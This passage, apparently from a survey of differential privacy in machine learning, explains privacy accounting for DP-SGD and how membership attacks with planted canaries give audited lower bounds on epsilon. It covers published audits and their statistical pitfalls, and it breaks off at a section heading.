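An unsampled step of DP-SGD has ρ = λ/(2σ²). For a sampled step with small q and moderate λ, ρ is roughly λq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2. In the example, at order 20, that is about 0.000065 per step and 0.65 for the run. The conversion adds ln(100,000)/19 = 0.61, for a total epsilon of 1.26. Raising the order shrinks the conversion term but increases the run's total ρ, and order 20 roughly minimizes their sum. The result matches the figure Abadi and colleagues published.

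Nearly half of that 1.26 comes from the conversion, which is where the method loses accuracy. Even for one unsampled step, where the exact epsilon is 0.93, RDP gives 1.23. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) proved a better conversion,

ε = ρ + ln((λ − 1)/λ) − (ln δ + ln λ)/(λ − 1),

which brings the example down to 1.04, now at order 17. The mathematics here is about as secure as it could be: *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both conversions. There is still something to gain. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the usual definition leaves out orders between 0 and 1, and that conversions without them are looser than necessary, even for plain normal noise.

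Gopi and colleagues note that lowering epsilon from 2 to 1 can let a trainer run four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget. A tighter accountant provides some of that reduction without any change to the training.

### Numerical privacy loss distributions

Moments are still a summary. The most accurate accountants work with the full distribution of the privacy loss. The loss of a run is the sum of the losses of its steps, so a program can compute its distribution directly. The method of Gopi and colleagues goes as follows:

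1. Cut the possible losses of one step into narrow bins and drop the extreme tails.
2. Use the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of combining distributions, to find the distribution of the sum over all T steps.
3. For any epsilon, compute delta as the average of 1 − e^(ε − Y), where Y is the total loss, counting only the cases in which Y exceeds ε.

Binning introduces a rounding error at each step. Gopi and colleagues shift the bins so that rounding doesn't change the average privacy loss, which makes the errors largely cancel. Over T steps, the total error then grows with √T instead of T, so much coarser bins are accurate enough. An earlier program of this type became unstable beyond 2,000 steps, but real training runs take 1,000 to 300,000.

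The method gives an upper bound on the true epsilon, which is a valid privacy guarantee, and a lower bound. The trainer can make the gap between them as small as computing time allows. Ordinary computer arithmetic limits how small delta can be, so the program accepts only values above 10⁻¹⁰.

Sarwate and colleagues describe a related approach, the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the loss distribution towards its tail and then applies a normal approximation there. A basic calculation of this kind, without rigorous error limits, gives an epsilon of 0.947 for the example. RDP with the sharper conversion therefore overstates epsilon by about 10%, and the original moments accountant overstates it by a third.

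### The central limit formula

The quickest calculation needs only a pocket calculator. The total privacy loss is a sum of many small independent amounts, so by the central limit theorem it should be close to normally distributed, and the whole run should behave like one release with normal noise. Bu and colleagues give its parameter as

μ = q·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In the example, q√T is 1, so μ = √(e^(1/16) − 1) = 0.254. The formula for normal noise then gives an epsilon of 0.94. Ten thousand steps at a sampling rate of 1% give almost the same privacy guarantee as a single step on the full dataset, where μ was 0.25.

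But 0.94 is only an approximation. The theorem holds in the limit as T grows and q√T approaches a constant, and it doesn't bound the error for a run of 10,000 steps. Here the formula gives slightly less than the saddle-point figure of 0.947. A provable epsilon must never be below the true value, so even an error this small rules out using 0.94 as one.

The error can be much larger when noise is weak. A few of the steps that include the record can then contribute very large losses, giving the total a fatter tail than a normal distribution. Bu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with σ = 0.7 for 45 passes over the data. Their formula gives an epsilon of 5.07, and the moments accountant gives 7.10. A saddle-point estimate for the same run gives roughly 5.6, so the formula's value is about 0.5 too low and the moments accountant's is about 1.5 too high. Gopi and colleagues found the same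 pattern at q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8.

Bu and colleagues presented their lower figures as stronger privacy guarantees. They also proposed reducing the noise until the formula's epsilon matched the one from the moments accountant. Some of that reduction would be safe because the moments accountant is loose, but the rest would leave the actual protection weaker than stated.

### What the software uses

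When McMahan and colleagues described TensorFlow Privacy in 2018, it used an RDP accountant and kept a ledger of every sampling and noise event, so that anyone could recompute epsilon later with a better accountant. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) cites three current packages: Google's dp_accounting, Opacus for PyTorch, and Microsoft's PRV Accountant, which implements the method of Gopi and colleagues. Both dp_accounting and Opacus offer an RDP accountant and a numerical one, and Opacus also includes the central limit formula. Two papers can therefore report different epsilons for identical training runs, even with the same library, if they use different accountants.

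### What the proof assumes

All of the upper bounds above describe the same attacker, who is stronger than most real ones.

Composition counts the privacy loss from every step's output, which assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, as if the trainer had published all 10,000. Most trainers release only the final model. Annamalai and colleagues call this assumption not entirely realistic, and say it is made because there are few ways to prove anything about the final model alone.

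**The attacker may choose the data and the gradients.** Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls some or all of the other records. The proof relies only on clipping to limit each gradient's length to C, so it also holds if the attacker picks the target's gradient directly at every step, as Modi and colleagues point out. The calculation treats every record as if its gradient had length C at every step. If a record's gradients never exceeded half that length, the formula would give an epsilon of about 0.44 in the example instead of 0.94.

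The calculation assumes that the trainer keeps the batches secret and draws them by Poisson sampling, which includes each example in a batch independently with a fixed probability. Abadi and colleagues assumed Poisson sampling "for ease of analysis", but said that in practice they shuffled the data and split it into batches for efficiency. Much later work also shuffles, but the epsilon for Poisson sampling does not automatically apply to shuffled batches.

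**The trainer fixes the number of steps and the noise level before training, so that neither depends on the private data.** Abadi and colleagues did this. A trainer who wants to stop when the model looks good on the private data, or to change the noise in response to that data, needs a privacy accountant designed for such adaptive choices.

The proof also assumes that the code clips every gradient and draws noise from a true normal distribution, which a computer can only approximate.

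### How the neighbouring relation changes epsilon

The epsilons given so far are for adding or removing one record. Modi and colleagues chose this relation because it gives the tightest analysis of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling. The zero-out relation gives the same epsilons, as long as the trainer divides by a fixed expected batch size.

When one record is replaced with another, the clipped sum can change by up to 2C instead of C. For the example, the equivalent central limit calculation gives μ = 0.50 and an epsilon of 2.0, a little more than twice the 0.94 for adding or removing a record. The training and its actual leakage are the same in both cases.

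The meaning of "record" matters at least as much. In McMahan and colleagues' framework, a record can be one training example, a small group of examples, or everything that one user contributed. The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a person has four photographs in the example's dataset and each counts as a separate record, then under Gaussian DP, μ for all four together is four times as large, and epsilon rises from 0.94 to about 4.5.

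### The cost of choosing the settings

De and colleagues leave the tuning runs out of their epsilon, as others do. Papernot and Steinke (2021) write in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that the privacy loss from tuning has received remarkably little attention and that practitioners often ignore it entirely. This is probably because a learning rate is a single number that looks too small to reveal anything about a person, and because the obvious way of counting, adding up the privacy loss from every run, can make a respectable epsilon look terrible.

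Papernot and Steinke first showed that the leak is possible. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 40 artificial data points without any privacy protection. Its one setting controlled how heavily training penalised errors. When they added eight outliers to the data, accuracy peaked with this setting at about 8. Without the outliers, raising it only made accuracy worse. Someone who saw the chosen value could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it rules out the common shortcut of tuning without privacy and then counting only the final private run.

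Picking the best of several training runs can weaken the privacy guarantee even when every run is private. Suppose that each run gives a bad result with probability p when a certain record is in the data and e^(−ε)·p when it is not. The best of m runs is bad only if all m are bad, which has probability p^m with the record and e^(−mε)·p^m without it. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(mε), so the worst-case epsilon for a fixed number of runs grows in proportion to that number.

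Papernot and Steinke analyse the remedy of making the number of runs random. The trainer draws the number of runs, K, from a chosen distribution, picks settings at random for each run, and releases only the best model. A bad final result may mean only that K was small, so it reveals much less. Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that if each run is ε-private with δ = 0 and K follows a geometric distribution, the whole search is 3ε-private. Papernot and Steinke improved this to 2ε by using a logarithmic distribution, in which the probability of k runs is proportional to (1 − γ)^k/k for a constant γ that sets the average. Neither limit depends on the average number of runs.

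DP-SGD has no finite epsilon at δ = 0, so they extended the result to RDP, where the privacy loss bound does rise with the number of runs, but only logarithmically. For the example, with an average of ten runs, their theorem and the sharper conversion give an epsilon of about 1.8, compared with 1.04 for a single run and about 3.7 for ten runs under ordinary composition.

Because the number of runs, K, is random, a search may stop after very few runs. With the logarithmic distribution, K is most likely to be 1, and even with an average of ten, more than a quarter of searches would stop after a single run. A Poisson distribution keeps K closer to its average. Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a small network on MNIST, repeating the search 500 times, and the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given epsilon.

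They conclude that counting the search may double or even triple epsilon, and they suggest reporting both figures if the total is unacceptably high. They also doubt that anyone can easily improve on their limits. The proofs cover only searches that pick settings at random. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings needs its own analysis.

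## How does a membership attack yield a lower bound on epsilon?

Epsilon describes the training procedure and not any one model, so the classic audit trains many models, some with a canary in the data and some without, and counts how often an attack correctly identifies which models were trained with it. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea first audited DP-SGD this way in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020).

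### The procedure

The auditor first settles the training settings, the value of delta and a confidence level, say 95%, and then works through these steps:

1. Choose a training set and a canary.
2. Train n models on the training set alone and n models on the training set plus the canary, with fresh random choices each time.
3. Give every model a score that should be higher if the canary was in its data. The simplest score is the negative of the model's error on the canary.
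4. Fix a threshold, and guess that the canary was present whenever the score exceeds it.
5. Count the false positives among the models without the canary and the false negatives among the models with it.
6. Turn each count into an upper limit on the true error rate. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95%.
7. Put the two limits, FPR⁺ and FNR⁺, into the direct and mirror inequalities and keep the larger result:

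ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − FNR⁺ − δ)/FPR⁺), ln((1 − FPR⁺ − δ)/FNR⁺) }.

Step 6 normally uses the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval is computed from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation, so it is valid for any number of models.

Suppose that n is 1,000 and the attack makes 309 errors of each kind. Both observed error rates are then 30.9%, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each is 33.9%. With these bounds, both inequalities give an audited epsilon of ln(66.1/33.9) = 0.67.

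A single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, so a poor choice of canary or score can make the bound low but not wrong. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) therefore treat auditing as a search for the datasets and outputs that give the largest bound in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They replace the single score with a list of numbers describing each model, such as its coefficients, and train a classifier to detect the canary's effect in the list. This let them audit random forests and other models besides neural networks.

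### The ceiling

Even a perfect attack can certify only a limited epsilon, because a finite number of trials cannot rule out a small error rate. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes no errors on 500 models per dataset. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on each error rate is the p for which (1 − p)^500 = 0.005, which is 1.05%. The audited epsilon is then ln(98.95/1.05), or 4.54, even if the training had no privacy at all.

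For a perfect attack at confidence 1 − γ, the ceiling is close to ln(n/ln(2/γ)):

| Models per dataset | Ceiling at 95% confidence | Ceiling at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.28 | 2.91 |
| 500 | 4.91 | 4.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.60 | 5.24 |
| 10,000 | 7.90 | 7.54 |
| 100,000 | 10.21 | 9.85 |

Doubling the number of models adds only 0.69 to the largest epsilon an audit can certify. To certify an epsilon of 8 at 99% confidence, an auditor would need about 15,800 models trained on each dataset and an attack that never failed. Real attacks do fail, and with 500 models per dataset, five false positives and five false negatives lower the bound from 4.54 to about 3.5.

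### The first audit of DP-SGD

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its proof shows. They needed a canary that would still have a detectable effect on the model after clipping, and they started with backdoor attacks. A backdoor attacker adds a pattern to some training images and gives them a wrong label, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. In this case, the pattern was a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of the image.

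Ordinary backdoors work by producing very large gradients, and clipping removes that advantage. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the backdoor gave an audited epsilon of at most 0.11 when training used clipping but no noise, even though training without noise has no finite provable epsilon.

Their own attack, ClipBKD, makes the canary's effect on the weights easier to detect rather than larger. In logistic regression, an example's gradient for the weights is a multiple of its input, so the example moves the weights along the direction of that input. If the ordinary examples vary a lot in that direction, their gradients also move the weights along it and hide the canary's effect. ClipBKD uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the training inputs vary least. It places an input of ordinary length in that direction and gives it the label to which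 the model assigns the lowest probability. Lu and colleagues found that the attack weakens when the data vary about equally in every direction, because no direction then has much less variation than the others.

ClipBKD can insert k copies of this example. Copies make the effect easier to detect, but the two datasets then differ in k records. If one record can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, k records can change it by a factor of e^(kε), so the auditor must divide the resulting lower bound by k. The calculation is slightly more complicated when δ is above zero. Dividing by k also reduces the largest lower bound the audit can produce. With 500 models per dataset and four copies, a perfect attack certifies only 4.54/4, or 1.14.

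The experiments audited logistic regression and a two-layer network with 32 neurons on three small tasks: telling T-shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and classifying customers by their purchases in Purchase-100. For CIFAR-10, the models took their inputs from a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, so the auditors had to search for an image whose features pointed in a direction in which the data varied little. The auditors trained 500 models per dataset to choose the threshold and another 500 per dataset to measure the error rates.

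On Purchase-100 with the two-layer network and a provable epsilon of 4, ClipBKD gave an audited epsilon of 0.46, while an earlier membership inference attack gave 0.04. In most settings the audited value was within about a factor of 12 of the provable one. Better proofs had already made the provable epsilon more than a thousand times smaller than the simplest analysis gave, and the audit ruled out another reduction of that size.

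The starting parameters mattered a great deal. These are the audited epsilons for the two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST with a clipping norm of 1:

| Provable epsilon | Same starting parameters every time | Usual random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| none (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

With a fixed start and no noise, the attack was perfect and the audited epsilon reached its ceiling. With a random start and no noise, the same attack gave an audited epsilon of only 0.42, because the models already differed so much from one another that the canary's effect was hard to see. The proof holds for any starting parameters, so its epsilon does not account for this randomness. The clipping norm also changed the audited epsilon, although the privacy accounting does not depend on it. With a random start and a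 provable epsilon of 8, the audited epsilon rose from 0.07 at C = 0.5 to 0.53 at C = 2. Either DP-SGD leaks less than its proof allows in these settings, or the attack was too weak. Later audits gave the attacker more access to determine which, since this audit could not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Converting through Gaussian DP

The two inequalities waste much of what an attack reveals about DP-SGD. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, replaced them with the trade-off function of Gaussian DP. Every attack's FNR must be at least G_μ(FPR), which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ). Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and rearranging gives

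μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

The right-hand side falls when either error rate rises, so substituting the Clopper-Pearson upper limits for both rates gives a valid lower bound on μ. The auditor then converts μ to epsilon at the chosen delta with the formula for Gaussian noise.

In the earlier example, the upper limits on both error rates were 33.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.661) is 0.416 and Φ⁻¹(0.339) is −0.416, μ is at least 0.83, which corresponds to a lower bound on epsilon of 3.54 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct route gave a lower bound of only 0.67 from the same 2,000 models. At μ = 1, where the exact epsilon is 4.38, the best possible attack can bring both error rates down to 30.9%.

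Even with infinitely many models, the direct route would give only ln(69.1/30.9), or 0.80, at this threshold. To reveal the full epsilon, an attack has to operate where the (ε, δ) lines touch the true curve, which happens only at extreme error rates. For μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the attack would have to flag about one in 19,000 of the models with the canary and one in 1.9 million of those without it. Estimating the frequency of such rare events directly takes tens of millions of trials. With the Gaussian formula, an auditor can estimate it from common outcomes, because the formula assumes the shape of the curve. On a worst-case dataset, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations to get a tight bound by the direct route and 1,000 by the Gaussian one.

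This saving depends on knowing the shape of the curve. Consider a procedure that reports whether the canary was present, but gives the wrong answer 30.9% of the time. Its error rates are the same as in the example and its true epsilon is 0.80, but the Gaussian conversion would wrongly give a lower bound of 3.54. Only the conversion from μ to epsilon requires an assumption about the curve's shape. The bound on μ holds without one, because error rates below the curve for a given μ always disprove μ-Gaussian DP. Annamalai and colleagues point out that several papers report epsilon and delta when their method tests Gaussian DP or a similar guarantee.

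For DP-SGD, the Gaussian assumption is exact for a single step that always includes the canary, and often close for a long run. It can fail when the canary enters batches at random. Nasr and colleagues tested a sampling rate of one quarter with weak noise, and the error rates they measured matched neither the Gaussian curve nor one computed numerically from the privacy loss. Faulty code may not produce a Gaussian curve either, so an auditor looking for bugs should be wary of an epsilon derived from this assumption.

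### Bayesian intervals

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, reduced the number of models in another way. Step 7 of the classic audit assumes that both error rates are at their upper limits at once, which is less likely than either being there alone. Their method works with the two rates jointly:

1. Before the experiment, give each error rate a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to favour no particular answer. It is the Beta(½, ½) distribution.
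2. After k errors in n trials, update it to Beta(½ + k, ½ + n − k).
3. Multiply the distributions for the two error rates to get a joint distribution.
4. For each epsilon, calculate how much of that joint distribution lies among the pairs of error rates that (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows. That share is the probability that the attack's true error rates are consistent with the given epsilon.
5. Read off the epsilons at which the probability reaches 5% and 95%.

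For an attack that is right 60% of the time, estimating epsilon to within 0.15 at the 90% level took about 1,500 trials with Clopper-Pearson and just over 500 with the Bayesian method. With 1,000 trials on real models, the Bayesian intervals were 34% to 40% narrower when both methods gave finite intervals. For CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy, the interval was 2.0 to 5.8 with Clopper-Pearson and 2.5 to 4.8 with the Bayesian method.

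The upper end of such an interval limits only what this attack would show with unlimited trials, and a stronger attack could exceed it. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that the quality of the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the attack. The lower end gives a probability for epsilon that depends on the prior, unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is constructed so that it rarely exceeds the true epsilon, whatever that value is. Nasr and colleagues also question whether the numerical approximation leaves a statistically sound lower bound. Clopper-Pearson is therefore probably the better choice for someone claiming that a program breaks its guarantee.

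Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried running several trials on each model by planting many canaries in it. For CIFAR-10 models with a provable epsilon of 10, spreading 1,000 trials over 100 models, or over only 10, gave nearly the same estimate as using 1,000 separate models. With the hardest canaries, using a single model gave a very different estimate. For models trained without privacy, reusing models considerably underestimated epsilon. Trials on the same model are not independent, so the stated confidence was not guaranteed.

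### Several random canaries per model

*Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous way to audit with several canaries per model. Simply comparing models trained with K canaries against models trained with none would cancel the benefit of the extra canaries, because those datasets differ in K records and the audit would have to exceed a limit of roughly Kε instead of ε.

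This design compares models trained with K canaries to models trained with K − 1, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The auditor tests each model in the first group for all K of its canaries, and each model in the second group for fresh canaries drawn the same way. Because the two datasets differ in only one record, there is no group-privacy penalty for using several canaries. And because the canaries are interchangeable, each of the K tests has the same chance of success and can count towards the same estimate.

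The datasets are now random, whereas differential privacy is defined for fixed ones. The argument still works because an inequality that holds for every fixed pair of neighbours also holds on average over random pairs. If the average violates it, some fixed pair must violate it too. Pillutla and colleagues call the averaged condition Lifted DP and prove that it is equivalent to the ordinary definition.

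Tests on one model share that model's noise, so they may succeed or fail together. K canaries would narrow the confidence interval by a factor of √K if their tests were independent, but the extra canaries would add nothing if the tests always agreed. Pillutla and colleagues measure the correlation from the test results and widen the interval accordingly.

For a simple sum with normal noise, Pillutla and colleagues reached an audited epsilon of 0.85 with 4,096 trials using several canaries, while an audit with a single canary needed 65,536. The gain was smaller for trained models. On Fashion-MNIST and Purchase-100 with 16 canaries, their method needed on average 2.3 times fewer models with sample canaries and 3.0 times fewer with gradient canaries. More canaries don't always help, because each adds randomness that partly hides the others and lowers the measured epsilon. They recommend about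 √n canaries for n trials. An audit still takes hundreds of training runs, which is too many for a large language model. Other researchers have since developed audits that need only one run.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

The auditor fixes the threshold in step 4, and the confidence level is correct only if the auditor does so without looking at the scores used to compute the bound. Jagielski and colleagues used half of their models to choose the threshold. Many later auditors instead tried every threshold on the same scores and reported the largest bound. At any one threshold, the bound exceeds the true value by chance at most 5% of the time, but the largest bound over hundreds of thresholds is more likely to exceed it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that such a bound is "technically not valid", but followed the practice because it had become common. They argued that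 every threshold gives the same bound under Gaussian DP, which is true only with unlimited data.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured how often choosing the best threshold after seeing the scores makes the bound too high. They simulated 10,000 audits per setting, using the best possible attack on a Gaussian procedure whose true μ they knew. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. At μ = 2, the share of audits with too high a bound rose from 1.8% with 100 scores per dataset to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. In a tight audit, a bound that is too high looks like a bug, so up to one in five audits of correct code could raise a false alarm.

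There are several valid ways to account for the choice of threshold. The auditor can choose the threshold on some of the models and compute the bound on the rest, as Jagielski and colleagues did. In a five-fold version, the auditor uses each fifth of the scores in turn to choose the threshold, divides the permitted error probability by five for each bound, and keeps the largest of the five bounds. A Bonferroni correction tests m thresholds fixed in advance and divides the error probability by m. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once by adding the same margin, √(ln(2/γ)/2n), to every error rate. That margin is large when errors are rare. With 500 models per dataset at 95% confidence, it is 6.1 percentage points, and a perfect attack could then certify an epsilon of only 2.74 instead of 4.91 when epsilon is computed directly from the error rates.

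Dorseuil and colleagues also reran earlier audits and recomputed their bounds. Each figure below is an average over 16 repetitions:

| Provable epsilon | Jagielski and colleagues, original method | Five-fold method | Nasr and colleagues, original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
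| 16 | – | – | 14.08 | 11.95 |

The first audit was valid but could be improved. The bounds of Nasr and colleagues fell by 15% to 93%, though the largest drop comes from an estimate that varied between repetitions by more than its own size. The bounds in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) fell by 5% to 32%. Selection bias does not explain all of these drops, because the valid methods are overcautious. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 1% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The best defensible figure therefore probably lies between the two columns. The older results are still useful as estimates of leakage, but not as lower bounds at 95% confidence.

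The same bias arises when an auditor tries several canaries or attacks and reports the most successful. Jagielski and colleagues reported the best result over one, two, four and eight copies of their canary and stated no correction for that choice. Dividing the error probability by four would have corrected for it, and lowers the ceiling for 500 models per dataset only from 4.54 to 4.31. The auditor also has to choose the correction before seeing the scores, because picking the largest of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias.

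## How does audited leakage change with what the attacker can see and insert?

After the work of Jagielski and colleagues, auditors gave the attacker more power and looked for the point at which the audited epsilon matches the provable one.

An attacker's power depends partly on what they can see and insert. They may see every intermediate model, as the standard proof assumes, or only the final model, or only the final model's outputs. With a sample canary, the attacker inserts an image and a label of their choice, and training determines the gradient. With a gradient canary, the attacker supplies the gradient directly, as a vector of norm C at each step. The most powerful attacker also chooses the whole dataset.

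Some of these powers are realistic in federated learning, where users' devices compute updates and send them to a server. A malicious participant can submit any gradient and watch the model change, but someone whose scan is in a hospital's dataset can do neither.

Annamalai and colleagues sort published audits of DP-SGD into a grid by what the attacker can see and insert. The table follows their grid and marks the cells where other papers disagree.

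| Attacker sees | Sample canary | Gradient canary | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every intermediate model | Disputed | Tight | Tight |
| Only the final model | Disputed | Not tight | Tight in a specially built case |

Papers often call the weakest combination, a sample canary with only the final model visible, "black-box" auditing. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* studied gradient canaries with only the final model visible. It let the attacker fix a sequence of gradients before training, and a clear gap remained when training used random batches.

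### Six attackers

In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers of increasing power on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records. On MNIST at a provable epsilon of 2, the weakest attacker did about as well as chance, while the strongest attacker's results implied an epsilon close to 2. The last column gives a selection of their results across all the datasets and privacy levels.

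| Attacker | Sees | Inserts | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Final model's outputs | A random ordinary record | 0.31 of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Static poisoning | Final model's outputs | One crafted example | Higher than API access on every dataset |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every model | One crafted example | 0.25 of 2 (Purchase) |
| Adaptive poisoning | Every model | A new crafted example at each step | 0.37 of 2 (Purchase) |
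| Gradient | Every model | A gradient at each step | 0.3 of 1 |
| Dataset | Every model | A gradient at each step, and all the other data | 3.6 of 4 |

The static attacker crafts an example by training similar models, then changing the pixels of an ordinary image to raise those models' error on it. This makes a model trained on the image differ more from one that wasn't. The adaptive attacker picks an image that never enters the training data and, at each training step, inserts an example designed to lower the model's error on that image.

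The gradient attacker watermarks the model by finding the parameters that change least early in training and inserting a gradient that pushes half of them up and half down. At every step, the attacker checks whether those parameters have moved in that pattern.

Ordinary examples also move the watermarked parameters a little. The dataset attacker removes this interference by labeling random inputs with the untrained model's predictions, which makes the gradients of those inputs vanish. The attacker also sets the learning rate to zero so that the noise can't move the model away from this state. Nobody would train a model this way, but the privacy proof covers any dataset and any settings.

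The rise in audited epsilon with stronger attackers partly reflects the number of trials. Nasr and colleagues ran the dataset attack a million times and the others 1,000 times, and they used the direct and mirror inequalities, which need many trials. At a provable epsilon of 2, if the trade-off curve is close to Gaussian, even a perfect attack with a threshold fixed in advance would typically certify only about 0.5 from 1,000 models on each side, and about 1.6 from a million. The 0.37 on Purchase is therefore much closer to the best possible result than a comparison with 2 suggests.

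The API attacker's 0.31 has the same problem. This attacker flagged 17 in 1,000 of the models trained with the record and 2 in 1,000 of those trained without it. Taken at face value, those rates imply an epsilon of about 2.1. The confidence limits lower it to 0.31 because two false positives are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

### What the match means for better proofs

The strongest attacker succeeds as often as the theory predicts. When every ordinary gradient is zero and the canary's gradient always has length C and the same direction, the attacker faces exactly the worst case that a numerical privacy accountant analyses.

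With enough trials, this attacker can therefore reach the accountant's epsilon, apart from rounding. That epsilon is about 0.95 in the earlier example of 10,000 steps, so any proof of a much lower epsilon for the same attacker must be wrong.

Better proofs had kept lowering the epsilon of models that people had already trained, but in 2021 Nasr and colleagues concluded that this era of "free privacy" was over. They were right that larger reductions need a different algorithm or a weaker attacker, though numerical accountants have since lowered epsilon a little more.

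They also used the ladder to judge which restrictions on the attacker would help most. Requiring natural data looked unpromising, because the dataset attacker did only marginally better than the gradient attacker. Hiding the intermediate models also seemed to gain little, because seeing them barely helped an attacker with a sample canary. Letting the attacker insert only samples, not gradients, seemed most promising. Their next audit supported the judgement about natural data but cast doubt on the other two.

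### Auditing every step

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found a way to audit a run on natural data for about the cost of two training runs. The classic audit gets one score from each trained model, whereas theirs gets two from each training step:

1. Draw two random batches from the same training data.
2. Clip and add up the gradients in each batch, and add separate noise to each sum.
3. Add the canary gradient to the second sum.
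4. Score each sum by its dot product with the canary gradient, which measures how far the sum extends in the canary's direction.
5. Update the model with the first sum only, and repeat.

A run of 2,500 steps gives 2,500 scores with the canary and 2,500 without it. The canary gradient is zero for every parameter except one, where it equals C. In a large model, ordinary gradients have almost no effect on any single parameter, so after rescaling, the two groups of scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means of 1 with the canary and 0 without it. The auditor uses the error rates to compute a lower bound on μ for a single step, works out the noise level it implies, and runs a privacy accountant at that noise level to get an epsilon for the whole run.

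The table shows the results at δ = 10⁻⁵. The CIFAR-10 columns are for a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, which reached 79% test accuracy at an epsilon of 8. "Random data" means images with random pixels and labels.

| Provable epsilon | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | Random data | CIFAR-10, Bayesian interval | CIFAR-10, direct inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 3.14 | 3.73 | 1.37 |
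| 8 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 7.14 | 7.09 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 12.42 | 13.14 | 13.95 | 5.25 |

The choice of data made little difference, so the proven privacy bound is nearly tight for natural datasets too, if the attacker can insert gradients and watch every step. Reruns by Dorseuil and colleagues showed that the audited bounds are somewhat too high because the auditors chose the threshold after seeing the scores.

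The canary is in the second sum at every step, so the audit tests clipping and noise but not random sampling. The final figure also includes the effects of sampling and of combining the steps, which the accountant calculates and the audit does not measure. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of audit would probably miss an error in how the program draws its batches.

They also tried sample canaries, with the attacker still seeing every step. They adjusted the pixels of an ordinary image until its gradient was as close as possible to a right angle with the average gradient of the data. This gave tight bounds with the Wide-ResNet for provable epsilons below 10, but much lower bounds with a simpler convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

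This result contradicts the survey by Annamalai and colleagues, which counts the cell as not tight and doesn't list the experiment there. But the auditors may have overestimated the leakage. They used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps, because the canary leaked most at the start. If they composed that estimate over the whole run, as they did with gradient canaries, they assumed that later steps leak just as much, although their own measurements show that those steps leak less.

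Watching every training step helps an attacker with a sample canary far more than the 2021 audit suggested. The 2021 attacker looked only at the model's error on the canary at each step, while the 2023 attacker compared each update with the canary's gradient. The 2021 attacker probably gained less because it made poor use of the intermediate models.

When Nasr and colleagues hid those models, the audited epsilon fell sharply. They trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it, all at a provable epsilon of 8. The audited epsilon was about 1.6 for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, lower for the other combinations, and zero for the random data. The networks that leaked less had test accuracy under 50%, compared with over 70% for the Wide-ResNet, so they may have learned less from every example, including the canary.

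When training used clipping but no noise, the same attack gave 26.8 at C = 1 and 41.0 at C = 10, out of a possible 44.0. These figures rely on the Gaussian conversion, which has little justification without Gaussian noise, but they show that the attacker could separate the two groups of models almost perfectly. The fall to 1.6 is therefore due to the noise, which left open whether a better attacker could still separate the groups when noise was added.

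### Choosing the starting parameters

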